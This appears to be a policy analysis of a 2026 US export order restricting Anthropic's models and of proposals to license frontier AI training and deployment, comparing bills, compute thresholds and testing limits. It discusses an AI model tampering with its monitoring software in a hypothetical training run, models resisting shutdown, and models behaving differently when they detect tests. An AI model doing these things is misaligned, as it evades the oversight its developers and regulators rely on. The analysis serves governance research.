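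§ 4817 has no such list of countries, which makes it the better basis for a worldwide control, but it requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce treats a technology as emerging. This made the choice of legal ground awkward for Commerce, since § 744.22 let it act quickly but was about particular countries. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the process in § 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether other models had the same capability.

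Other laws would not have solved the problem. The president's emergency economic powers cover services as well as goods, and the Treasury Department has used them to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But Congress excluded "informational materials", such as books and films, from those powers, and Fable 5's answers might count as such materials. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single legal regime squarely supported the order.

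### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working to add the missing authority before the order. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* 369 to 22. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that ECRA lets the government control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item elsewhere through a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. This would cover a person in Toronto using a model in Virginia, and probably a foreign student in Boston using the same model.

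Opponents of the June order see the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked this power, because the House would have had little reason to grant a power the department already had. The inference is reasonable, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, and one chamber's vote in 2026 can't establish what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. The three BIS opinions are stronger evidence because they show how the agency understood its own rules.

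The bill would give the Secretary clear authority to regulate remote access but add little protection for the companies affected. The Secretary would have to inform certain congressional committees of planned regulations on remote access, but would not need their approval. The bill contains no test for when a model is dangerous enough to restrict and no deadline for lifting a restriction. If it had been in force, Lutnick could have issued much the same order with a stronger legal basis.

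The Senate has not passed the House bill, which PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists as pending in the Senate Banking Committee. A Senate version from December 2025 is in the same committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. BIS restricted the rental of computing power in November without waiting for either bill to pass, but it did so by requiring a license for the delivery of physical chips, which is clearly an export. No chips are delivered when a foreign user sends a prompt to a server in the United States.

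### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Although the company was American, the order barred those developers from using Fable 5 without a license, so even a perfect nationality check would have disrupted its work. Legion asked the court to strike down the order and said it would seek an injunction while the case went on.

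Legion's complaint argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and other statutes allow, including the law on emergency economic powers, and that the models' answers were protected informational materials. Such a case is hard to win, partly because ECRA exempts most actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies for acting arbitrarily or without explanation. A plaintiff therefore does better to argue that an order exceeded the agency's powers than that it was badly reasoned. Legion could make that argument because BIS's own opinions put remote use outside the regulations. But judges are often reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security, as the appeals court's September ruling on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic shows.

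No judge decided the question. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic had not joined the suit. A developer in Anthropic's position has a strong reason to negotiate, because a lawsuit can take months and a competitor may release a better model in the meantime. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer with no ruling against the practice, and quite possibly withdraw the letter before a court reached the merits.

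### The under secretary's testimony

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, confirmed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review of the order and said none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. An application to share Fable 5 would therefore have needed review by more officials than the order that required the license.

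That answers the House members' question if the order rested on § 744.22, the provision on military intelligence. But to the extent that Commerce relied on § 4817, the usual practice for is-informed letters doesn't explain why it could skip the process in that section.

Kessler denied that BIS had acted on a phone call and said it had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. The department has not published any CAISI assessment from before June 12. According to Anthropic, CAISI's testers later praised both the original safeguards and the new ones.

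The president's executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary process for developers to show models to the government before release. A member asked what would happen if the next developer did not take part. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict such a developer's model, and that companies were now aware of this.

### What the order controlled

The order restricted access to the models quickly but very imprecisely. Hundreds of millions of people lost a product within hours of one letter, whereas BIS had spent months investigating a single chip buyer in Singapore. The order was lawful and covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If it had been able to, an American criminal would have kept access. The list of June 26 was more precise because officials named the organizations that could have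 Mythos 5, but it left foreign governments and companies waiting for a decision in Washington. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that customers who face strict controls look for alternatives and encourage other countries to build them, as happened with satellites and encryption.

The order did much less to help people control the system. It did not require Anthropic to change how the model was trained, and the company's American staff could keep running it. In the bypass, the model followed a user's instructions when Anthropic wanted it to refuse, so the dispute was about misuse. Nobody claimed that the model had resisted correction. Anthropic's October disclosure of unintended actions on real websites included Mythos 5, but those actions had nothing to do with the nationality of its users.

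Some of Anthropic's June promises could still improve control over future systems. The company said it would give the government earlier access to its most capable models, share the safeguards for independent testing, assign staff to work with the evaluators, and provide computing power for joint research. Evaluators could use that access to test whether a model accepts correction, as well as whether it helps hackers. Anthropic offered these measures while its models were offline or had only just received clearance to return. Export law sets no standard for the test results.

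The order may also have slowed the repair that officials wanted. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein pointed out that some of them might be the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI export controls, says in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rule because of the rule's effect on American business. Even 4E091 had let regular employees of any nationality access a company's weights.

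Anthropic trained the new classifier while the restrictions were in force, so the restrictions didn't make the work impossible. But Lutnick's June 26 exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff mentioned only Mythos 5. Under its terms, a Canadian safety researcher in the company's San Francisco office could work on Mythos 5 again, but for another four days needed a license to work on Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic was repairing.

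## Proposals for licenses to train and deploy

The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic in June because some of the company's users were foreign. No US statute gives officials a similar power over an American company that trains a model in the United States and offers it only to Americans. Several proposals would fill that gap, though most would not require a license.

### Where the law could require permission

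A government could require a developer to get permission before it gathers a large number of chips, starts a training run, uses the model internally, releases it to customers, or publishes the weights. In an example from Smith (2024), *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Microsoft would need a license for a data center, and OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to release it.

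Officials know less about a model the earlier they require a license. When they license a data center, even the owner may not yet know which models will run there. A license for internal use would fall between the training and deployment licenses, and officials could test the finished model before engineers gave it access to the company's code and servers. Permission to publish the weights is the last useful point of control, because publication can't be undone.

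Smith also lists the option of licensing only releases, but refusing a license to any developer that ignored the government's rules during training. Developers could then start training without waiting for approval, but the rule wouldn't deter a company that wanted the model mainly for its own research. Smith warns that rules for release alone would also come too late if another country had already stolen the model from a poorly secured training cluster.

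### Early support for licensing

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. In July, Markus Anderljung and a large group of researchers, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards and reporting duties for the most capable models, with licensing as one way to enforce them. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then put forward a framework that included licenses for advanced models.

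President Biden issued a milder executive order that October. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, but not to wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

OpenAI now favors something weaker than the agency Altman proposed. Under its 2026 proposal for federal law, an evaluator would examine models but could not block their release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block or reverse a release.

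### ControlAI's three licenses

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed the fullest licensing scheme. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require companies to get a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to submit a detailed plan for managing the risks, including how they would shut the system down. Data centers above 10^17 FLOP a second would need a compute license, and their owners would have to track the hardware and verify their customers' identities. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application license, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product was similar to a licensed one and not significantly more capable.

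The regulator would be an independent commission. The president would nominate its members from both parties, and the Senate would confirm them. Industry fees could fund the commission. A separate security board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

A data center with about 100 H100 chips, or 13 servers, would need a license. Biden's reporting threshold was a thousand times higher. At 40% of peak speed, 100 H100s would take almost eight years to reach the 10^25 FLOP at which the training license begins. A low threshold makes it harder to split a large cluster into small ones, but it would bring many universities and ordinary businesses into a system meant for frontier developers.

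ControlAI would also ban some systems outright, including any AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The regulator could take away a violator's licenses, delete its systems and pursue it criminally. The version of the scheme for other countries bans systems without a "safety case", which ControlAI describes as robust arguments for why the AI won't use its dangerous capabilities. The same clause in the US version has a stray negative and, read literally, allows only systems for which nobody can make a safety case. The intended meaning is clear enough, but a statute would need to correct the wording, because the safety case is the closest thing the scheme has to a test for granting a license.

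Neither version lets applicants appeal or sets a deadline for the regulator's decision, so a developer that had waited a year for an answer still could not train its model.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's position has become stricter over the past six months. Its June framework (Anthropic, 2026) proposed rules for developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. The rules would require these developers to test their models for four catastrophic risks, including loss of control, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator.

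One of several ways the framework offers lawmakers to stop an unsafe model is to let an agency ban a developer from deploying further models after a violation, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk, and lawmakers could require it to sue for a court order instead of imposing the ban itself. Because the agency could act only after a violation, a developer that met its duties would not have to wait for approval.

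In November Amodei outlined legislation with five principles. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, quotes most of the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could use a defined administrative process to block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".

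Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, considers this close to a license to train, because an agency could stop a run even if no disaster were imminent. The outline is milder than a license in one respect, because it would let the government block training but does not clearly require developers to get approval before they begin. Legislators would have to settle this, since an overworked agency would delay every developer if approval were required and none if it were not.

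The fourth principle concerns AI systems that help build their successors. Amodei describes a spectrum from using models to write code for filtering training data, which companies have done for years, to a future model that might build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. ControlAI would not allow AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems at all. Amodei would instead impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a significantly more capable model could not help improve future frontier models. The company could still use it for other work.

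A fixed waiting period needs no official decision, so it isn't a license. But Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. An agency that kept extending the period would in effect be refusing permission for one kind of internal use.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress that Lifland expects, the first delay would be about two weeks and the second about four.

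The two disagree about how to slow development further. Amodei would have an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security have improved to match, which rewards developers for making models safer. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, partly because he doubts that anyone can yet assess the risks well enough. A compute cap is easier to check, but it applies equally to careful and careless developers.

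### Three bills in Congress

Two years after their framework, U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which does not include a licensing system. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a testing program at the Energy Department. They would have to give the department whatever it needed, possibly including the model weights. A developer that refused could not deploy its system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying it anyway.

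The department would test for loss of control and deceptive behavior, among other things, and report the results to the developer. No result would stop a release, because the bill sets no pass mark. The bill therefore creates a testing duty, even though it contains a ban on deployment. It doesn't say clearly whether a developer may release a system before the tests finish. If not, a slow department could hold up a release indefinitely, and the duty would work much like a license. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

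The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also starts at 10^26 operations but places more duties on larger developers. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. The statement covers details such as the company's name, addresses and owners. Officials could not reject it over objections to the model, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing.

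The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. At least every six months, the organization would assess whether the developer was managing catastrophic risk acceptably, including risk from models it used only internally. Verification organizations would need a license from the Commerce Department, but the models would not.

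To meet the bill's definition of acceptable management, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might cure several diseases could therefore be allowed a larger chance of disaster than one that writes advertisements, and the verifier would have to put a value on both the benefits and the risk.

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the training, internal use or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. If the Secretary missed the 30-day deadline, the order would lapse, and the Secretary could issue another only if the facts were materially different. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed,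 and the company could challenge it in federal court.

These limits are much tighter than those on the June order against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not rule out another letter like Lutnick's in June, which cited the risk of diversion to military-intelligence users. A future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground.

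The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems whose training would cost over $100 million at the market price of cloud computing, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. At $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price fell by half, the same amount would pay for twice as many, so the bill would cover fewer models of a given size as computing got cheaper.

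Companies would have to be able to stop a system, cut off users and shut it down entirely. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents, including when a system interferes with a shutdown instruction or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, even if nobody is hurt. Read broadly, the second kind of incident could cover some of the unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would fail, but the company could still go to a federal appeals court.

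Of the three bills, this one does the most for control over the system itself, because it requires developers to keep a working means of stopping their models. It is not a license either, since no one needs permission to train or release a model.

Congress has been slow to take up any of the three bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, with text dated July 22, 2026. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) announced the third bill a day later in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the sponsors of all three were still seeking support in mid-September. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI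 before the November elections, and President Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

All three bills will expire unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. According to Parekh, Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, which would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

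### An industry-funded regulator

Another proposal would give the job to a private, industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and fines or expels violators. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

FINRA membership works much like a license, because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member. An AI equivalent would be a licensing system only if the law barred nonmembers from training or releasing frontier models. If membership were voluntary, a developer that was refused permission could leave and go ahead anyway. A private body could pay higher salaries than the government and hire experts faster, but the companies it supervised would fund it.

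### The European Union's rules

The EU regulates large models without licensing them. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". ControlAI's training license has the same threshold, but under the Act, a developer that crosses it only has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. A developer that offers the model in the EU must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

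The developer can release the model without prior approval. The Commission can later examine the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

### The proposals compared

Only ControlAI's scheme would clearly require a license to train:

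| Proposal | Trigger | Moment | Decision-maker | Standard of proof | If the authority is silent | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 10^25 FLOP | Before training | Independent commission | Not defined; the applicant submits a risk plan | Developer must wait | None given |
| Amodei | New frontier models; no figure | Training, internal use or release | Government agency | "Unacceptable risk" | Developer can apparently proceed | Process not yet defined |
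| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | When an imminent risk appears | Commerce Secretary | "Adequate evidence" of imminent catastrophic risk | Developer can proceed; a provisional order lapses | Hearing, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | After an incident | Homeland Security Secretary | Finding that an incident occurred | Developer can proceed, but a request to reconsider an order fails | Federal appeals court |
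| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | Before release | Energy Secretary, for testing only | None; no pass mark | Unclear | None given |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Mostly after release | European Commission | "Serious and substantiated" concern, for risk measures | Developer can proceed | EU courts |

The rule for license applications that the agency doesn't answer may matter more than the compute threshold. Every frontier developer would exceed 10^26 operations, so raising the threshold from 10^25 would mostly exempt smaller companies. But if the agency had too few experts to review applications, all frontier training would stop under ControlAI's scheme and none would stop under the FRONTIER Act.

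### One training run under two schemes

Suppose a very large American developer plans a training run of 10^27 FLOP. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, the run needs about 290,000 chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster costs about $14 million a day. On day 60, engineers find that an early version of the model, which they already use for coding, has been disabling part of the software that monitors it.

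Under ControlAI's scheme, the data center would need a compute license and the developer would need a training license before day 1. If the regulator took 30 days longer than expected, the idle cluster would cost about $420 million. The officials would judge a plan written before anyone knew about the problem on day 60. The most useful thing they approved would probably be the plan's shutdown procedure, since the developer would already have agreed when and how to stop. If the developer carried on, the security board could order it to shut the model down. The engineers' use of the model to write training code might also violate the ban on AI systems that improve other AI.

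Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would file its disclosure statement, hire a verifier and start on day 1 without waiting. The verifier must report at least every six months, so the whole run could fit between two regular reports. If the behavior on day 60 materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it to the Commerce Department by day 63.

If the verifier decides that day that its last favorable assessment no longer holds, it has until day 70 to send a new report to the department and the developer. The developer then has a week to reply, and the verifier has another week to judge the reply. The department could receive the reply and the verifier's judgment as late as day 91. None of these steps stops the training run, which would have nine days left by then.

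The emergency route is faster. If the verifier concludes on day 63 that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter by day 66 to the Commerce Secretary, who could stop the run at once. But the term means a present or impending danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A model that tampers with its monitoring may not meet that standard. If it doesn't, the developer could legally finish the run and release the model with a published report.

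Ordinary fines might not deter the developer much. The maximum fine for failing to report or cooperate with the verifier is $1 million a day per violation, a fourteenth of what the cluster costs. Violating an emergency order carries fines of up to $10 million a day and up to 10 years in prison for people who do so willfully.

Amodei's principles would fall between the two. The developer would assess the model's risks before day 1, and embedded evaluators might spot the tampering before the engineers reported it. The government could stop the run without finding that disaster was imminent. If it let the run finish, the model could not help develop its successor until at least day 160.

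### What existing law allows

Without new legislation, a president who wanted to license training would have to rely on existing laws. The most likely starting point is the Defense Production Act, because Biden's reporting order used the act's power to collect information from industry. The act also lets the president make companies put defense orders first and allocate scarce materials and facilities. Those powers might justify taking time on a training cluster for a military project, but they are a poor basis for forbidding a company to train a model for itself.

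The president can use emergency economic powers only in response to an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and the powers mainly cover transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The government could use them against a Chinese lab's American subsidiary. The risk that an American company loses control of its own model is a domestic problem, although many AI companies have foreign investors and customers.

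The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, and the government maintains that this applies even to designs that private individuals work out themselves. The Energy Department might therefore act against a model that revealed such designs. Smith suggests that the department could license AI, partly because it has experience with this kind of information. But the act would not cover a model that was dangerous because it could hack or resist correction.

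The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and its settlements often bind them for years. It could punish a developer that lied about its safety testing, but it has no general power to require approval before training. Government agencies can also refuse to buy untested models. A developer could give up government sales, though the largest would be reluctant to.

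Courts would probably be skeptical of a national licensing system built from these pieces. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Deciding whether a whole industry may build its main product plausibly qualifies. A lasting license requirement therefore needs a new statute.

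States already license doctors, builders and many others, and they could try to license AI developers too. The FRONTIER Act would largely stop them. It would bar new state rules in several areas, including any rule that, because of catastrophic risk, requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model. The act would not create a federal license instead. Amodei wants most federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

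### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants

In an essay published with Anthropic's June framework, Amodei compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for an AI regulator. The comparison supports some kinds of license better than others.

An aircraft manufacturer can build a prototype without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, but needs a certificate before flying it, even for tests. Before selling the aircraft for ordinary use, the company needs a certificate for the design and another for each finished aircraft. A drug company can make a new molecule without permission, but must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing it on people. It can start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects. To sell the drug, the company needs a separate approval, which requires substantial evidence that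 the drug works and proof that it is safe enough.

Both industries need permission for the stage between building a product and selling it. The closest equivalent in AI is internal use. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not cover internal use, because it restricts only systems that leave the developer's custody. The FRONTIER Act requires reports on internal use but no approval. Lawmakers could apply the FDA's 30-day rule to this stage. The developer would submit its test results, wait 30 days and then start using the model unless officials objected, so a slow agency could not delay the work indefinitely.

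Nuclear plant licensing is the best precedent for a training license, because a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission even to build a reactor. But a reactor may run for 60 years, so its owner can tolerate a long review. In 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which is fast for that industry. If an AI developer waited 18 months to start training, its competitors would have long since surpassed the model it planned to build. A reactor also stays where it was built and uses fuel that inspectors can account for, whereas someone can copy a model in minutes, and the model can be useful or dangerous before its training ends.

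The aviation comparison is weakest on standards of proof. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of such a failure from the failure rates of parts and known physics, but no one can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. Some users also deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards, whereas airline passengers rarely try to bring down the plane.

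An airline needs further approval to redesign its flight controls after certification, but AI developers change their models all the time. Reviewing every update would overwhelm any agency, while exempting updates would let a developer license a weak model and then improve it. ControlAI proposes automatically approving products without significant gains in capability, and the FRONTIER Act requires a new published report only after a "substantial modification". Both approaches require someone to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a different model.

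## Can a licensing authority recognize a dangerous system?

A licensing law has to define who needs a license. Most proposals do this by training compute, which is a fair guide to where the most capable models will come from. Officials then have to decide who gets a license, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a model will keep accepting correction.

### The case for counting operations

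A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, because it has to reserve the chips. Officials can therefore apply a compute threshold before there is a model to test. They can also check the developer's figure, since a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies a large data center for weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count only five to ten American companies that build frontier systems, so a high threshold exempts nearly everyone else.

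Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a further reason to act before training. Since a few chips can run a finished model, a government that wants to contain a dangerous one has to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because the developer can't prove to a rival government that no copies remain. If this is right, a license does the most good before training, when officials know the least about the model.

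Compute measures the size of a training run and reveals little about how the finished model behaves. Two models trained with the same compute can respond differently to correction, so officials can use a compute threshold only to choose which models to examine. This is enough to bring dangerous models under review, provided that their training compute stays above the threshold.

### The same ability for less compute

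A threshold based on training compute may not catch dangerous models for long. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to the International AI Safety Report, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, compares GPT-3, from 2020, with a small OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and scores much better on a standard knowledge test. The comparison implies that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year. The article's best guess from all the evidence is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

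Other estimates vary even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found yearly reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, but describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the figure in its title. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works.)

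Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the price and chip speed used in the earlier examples, that run costs about $139 million. Other developers could then match it as follows:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Cost after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10^25 | $35 million | 3 years 4 months |
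| 10× | 10^24 | $1.4 million | 1 year |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 | 7 months |

The evidence doesn't show which row is closest. Developers rarely publish their training compute, the estimates mostly ignore gains from later training, and some models do better on benchmarks than in real use. But even in the slowest row, the compute needed for the ability would fall below a 10^26 threshold almost at once, because the first model starts exactly at the threshold. A legislature that wants a threshold to last has to set it well below the level at which it expects danger, and the threshold then covers many harmless models.

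Epoch AI thinks better training data, including data written by stronger models, explains a large part of the gains. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with about 3% of that model's training compute. But a developer can only distill an ability that another model already has, so the first developer to produce a new ability has to do it without a teacher model, which usually takes a very large training run.

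Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with its predecessor. According to Epoch AI, it found the transformer 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that the apparent progress would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. This strengthens the case for thresholds, because developers limited to small runs would gain less from each new method. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the amount that most bills regulate. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in one recent year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation.

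The FRONTIER Act sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires the Commerce Department to review it every two years, taking gains in efficiency into account. Oddly, the department can only raise the threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to lower it. The drafters were presumably worried that a fixed threshold would cover more ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper, but it can also miss more dangerous models over the same period.

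### Compute after training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering and does better the longer it reasons. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A training threshold does not count the compute a model uses when it answers. That compute is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

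Tools and extra copies increase what a model can do without changing its training compute. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A threshold based on training compute does not distinguish between 30,000 copies with access to company servers and one copy in a chat window.

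Training has become harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count failed runs, or the compute another model used to generate the training data. They also ask whether every use might count as training if a model keeps learning after release. Export entry 4E091 had detailed rules on training data from other models. The FRONTIER Act counts the original run and later modifications but doesn't mention the cost of generating the data, so a developer might keep a distilled model below the threshold.

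These are drafting problems, and a competent agency could solve most of them for a few years. The growing amount of compute used to run models after training is a more serious problem, because no definition of training will cover it.

### Triggers based on capability or company size

A license requirement based on a model's capabilities directly addresses what officials fear, but they can't test a model before it is trained. Such a requirement therefore suits a license for internal use or release much better than a license to train.

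A licensing authority also needs a way to measure capability. The best-known measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size the way a thermometer does.

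This objection is more damaging to forecasts than to triggers. A trigger only has to sort models into those above and below a threshold, which doesn't require equal units. Choosing a threshold that corresponds to danger is harder, because a horizon of 20 or 200 hours has no obvious connection to whether a model could escape control.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute. Accountants already know how to measure spending, and a developer can't avoid the rules by training a smaller model. The rules could also cover everything the company does, including models it never releases and its defenses against employees who might sabotage safety systems.

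However, a spending threshold misses small companies that copy earlier work. In the table's middle row, a company could reproduce the dangerous ability after two years for $1.4 million, far below any threshold meant for the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because a company escapes most of its duties if it falls short on either compute or money. Lawmakers could close part of the gap by applying those duties to companies that meet either test, though this would cover more companies.

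Any of these triggers would probably catch the first developer to build a system able to escape control, since that developer is likely to be one of a handful that officials can already name. They would not reliably catch those who copy the ability later, so the assumption that an authority can identify dangerous systems is fairly safe for the first one but weakens each year after that.

### What a clean test record proves

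Suppose the rules do pick out the right model, and its developer reports that it accepted correction in all 10,000 tests. If the tests are independent, officials can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than 3 times in 10,000. This is because a model that misbehaves with probability *p* in each test has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of showing no failures in *n* tests, and that chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

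Even that limit allows many failures when a model is heavily used. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, so a failure rate just under the limit would mean nearly 300,000 failures in a month. To be equally confident that the average was below one failure a month, the developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure.

Most failures would be trivial, like the false police tip that a spam filter caught. But the calculation also favors the tests by assuming that they resemble real use. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, and in that case more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

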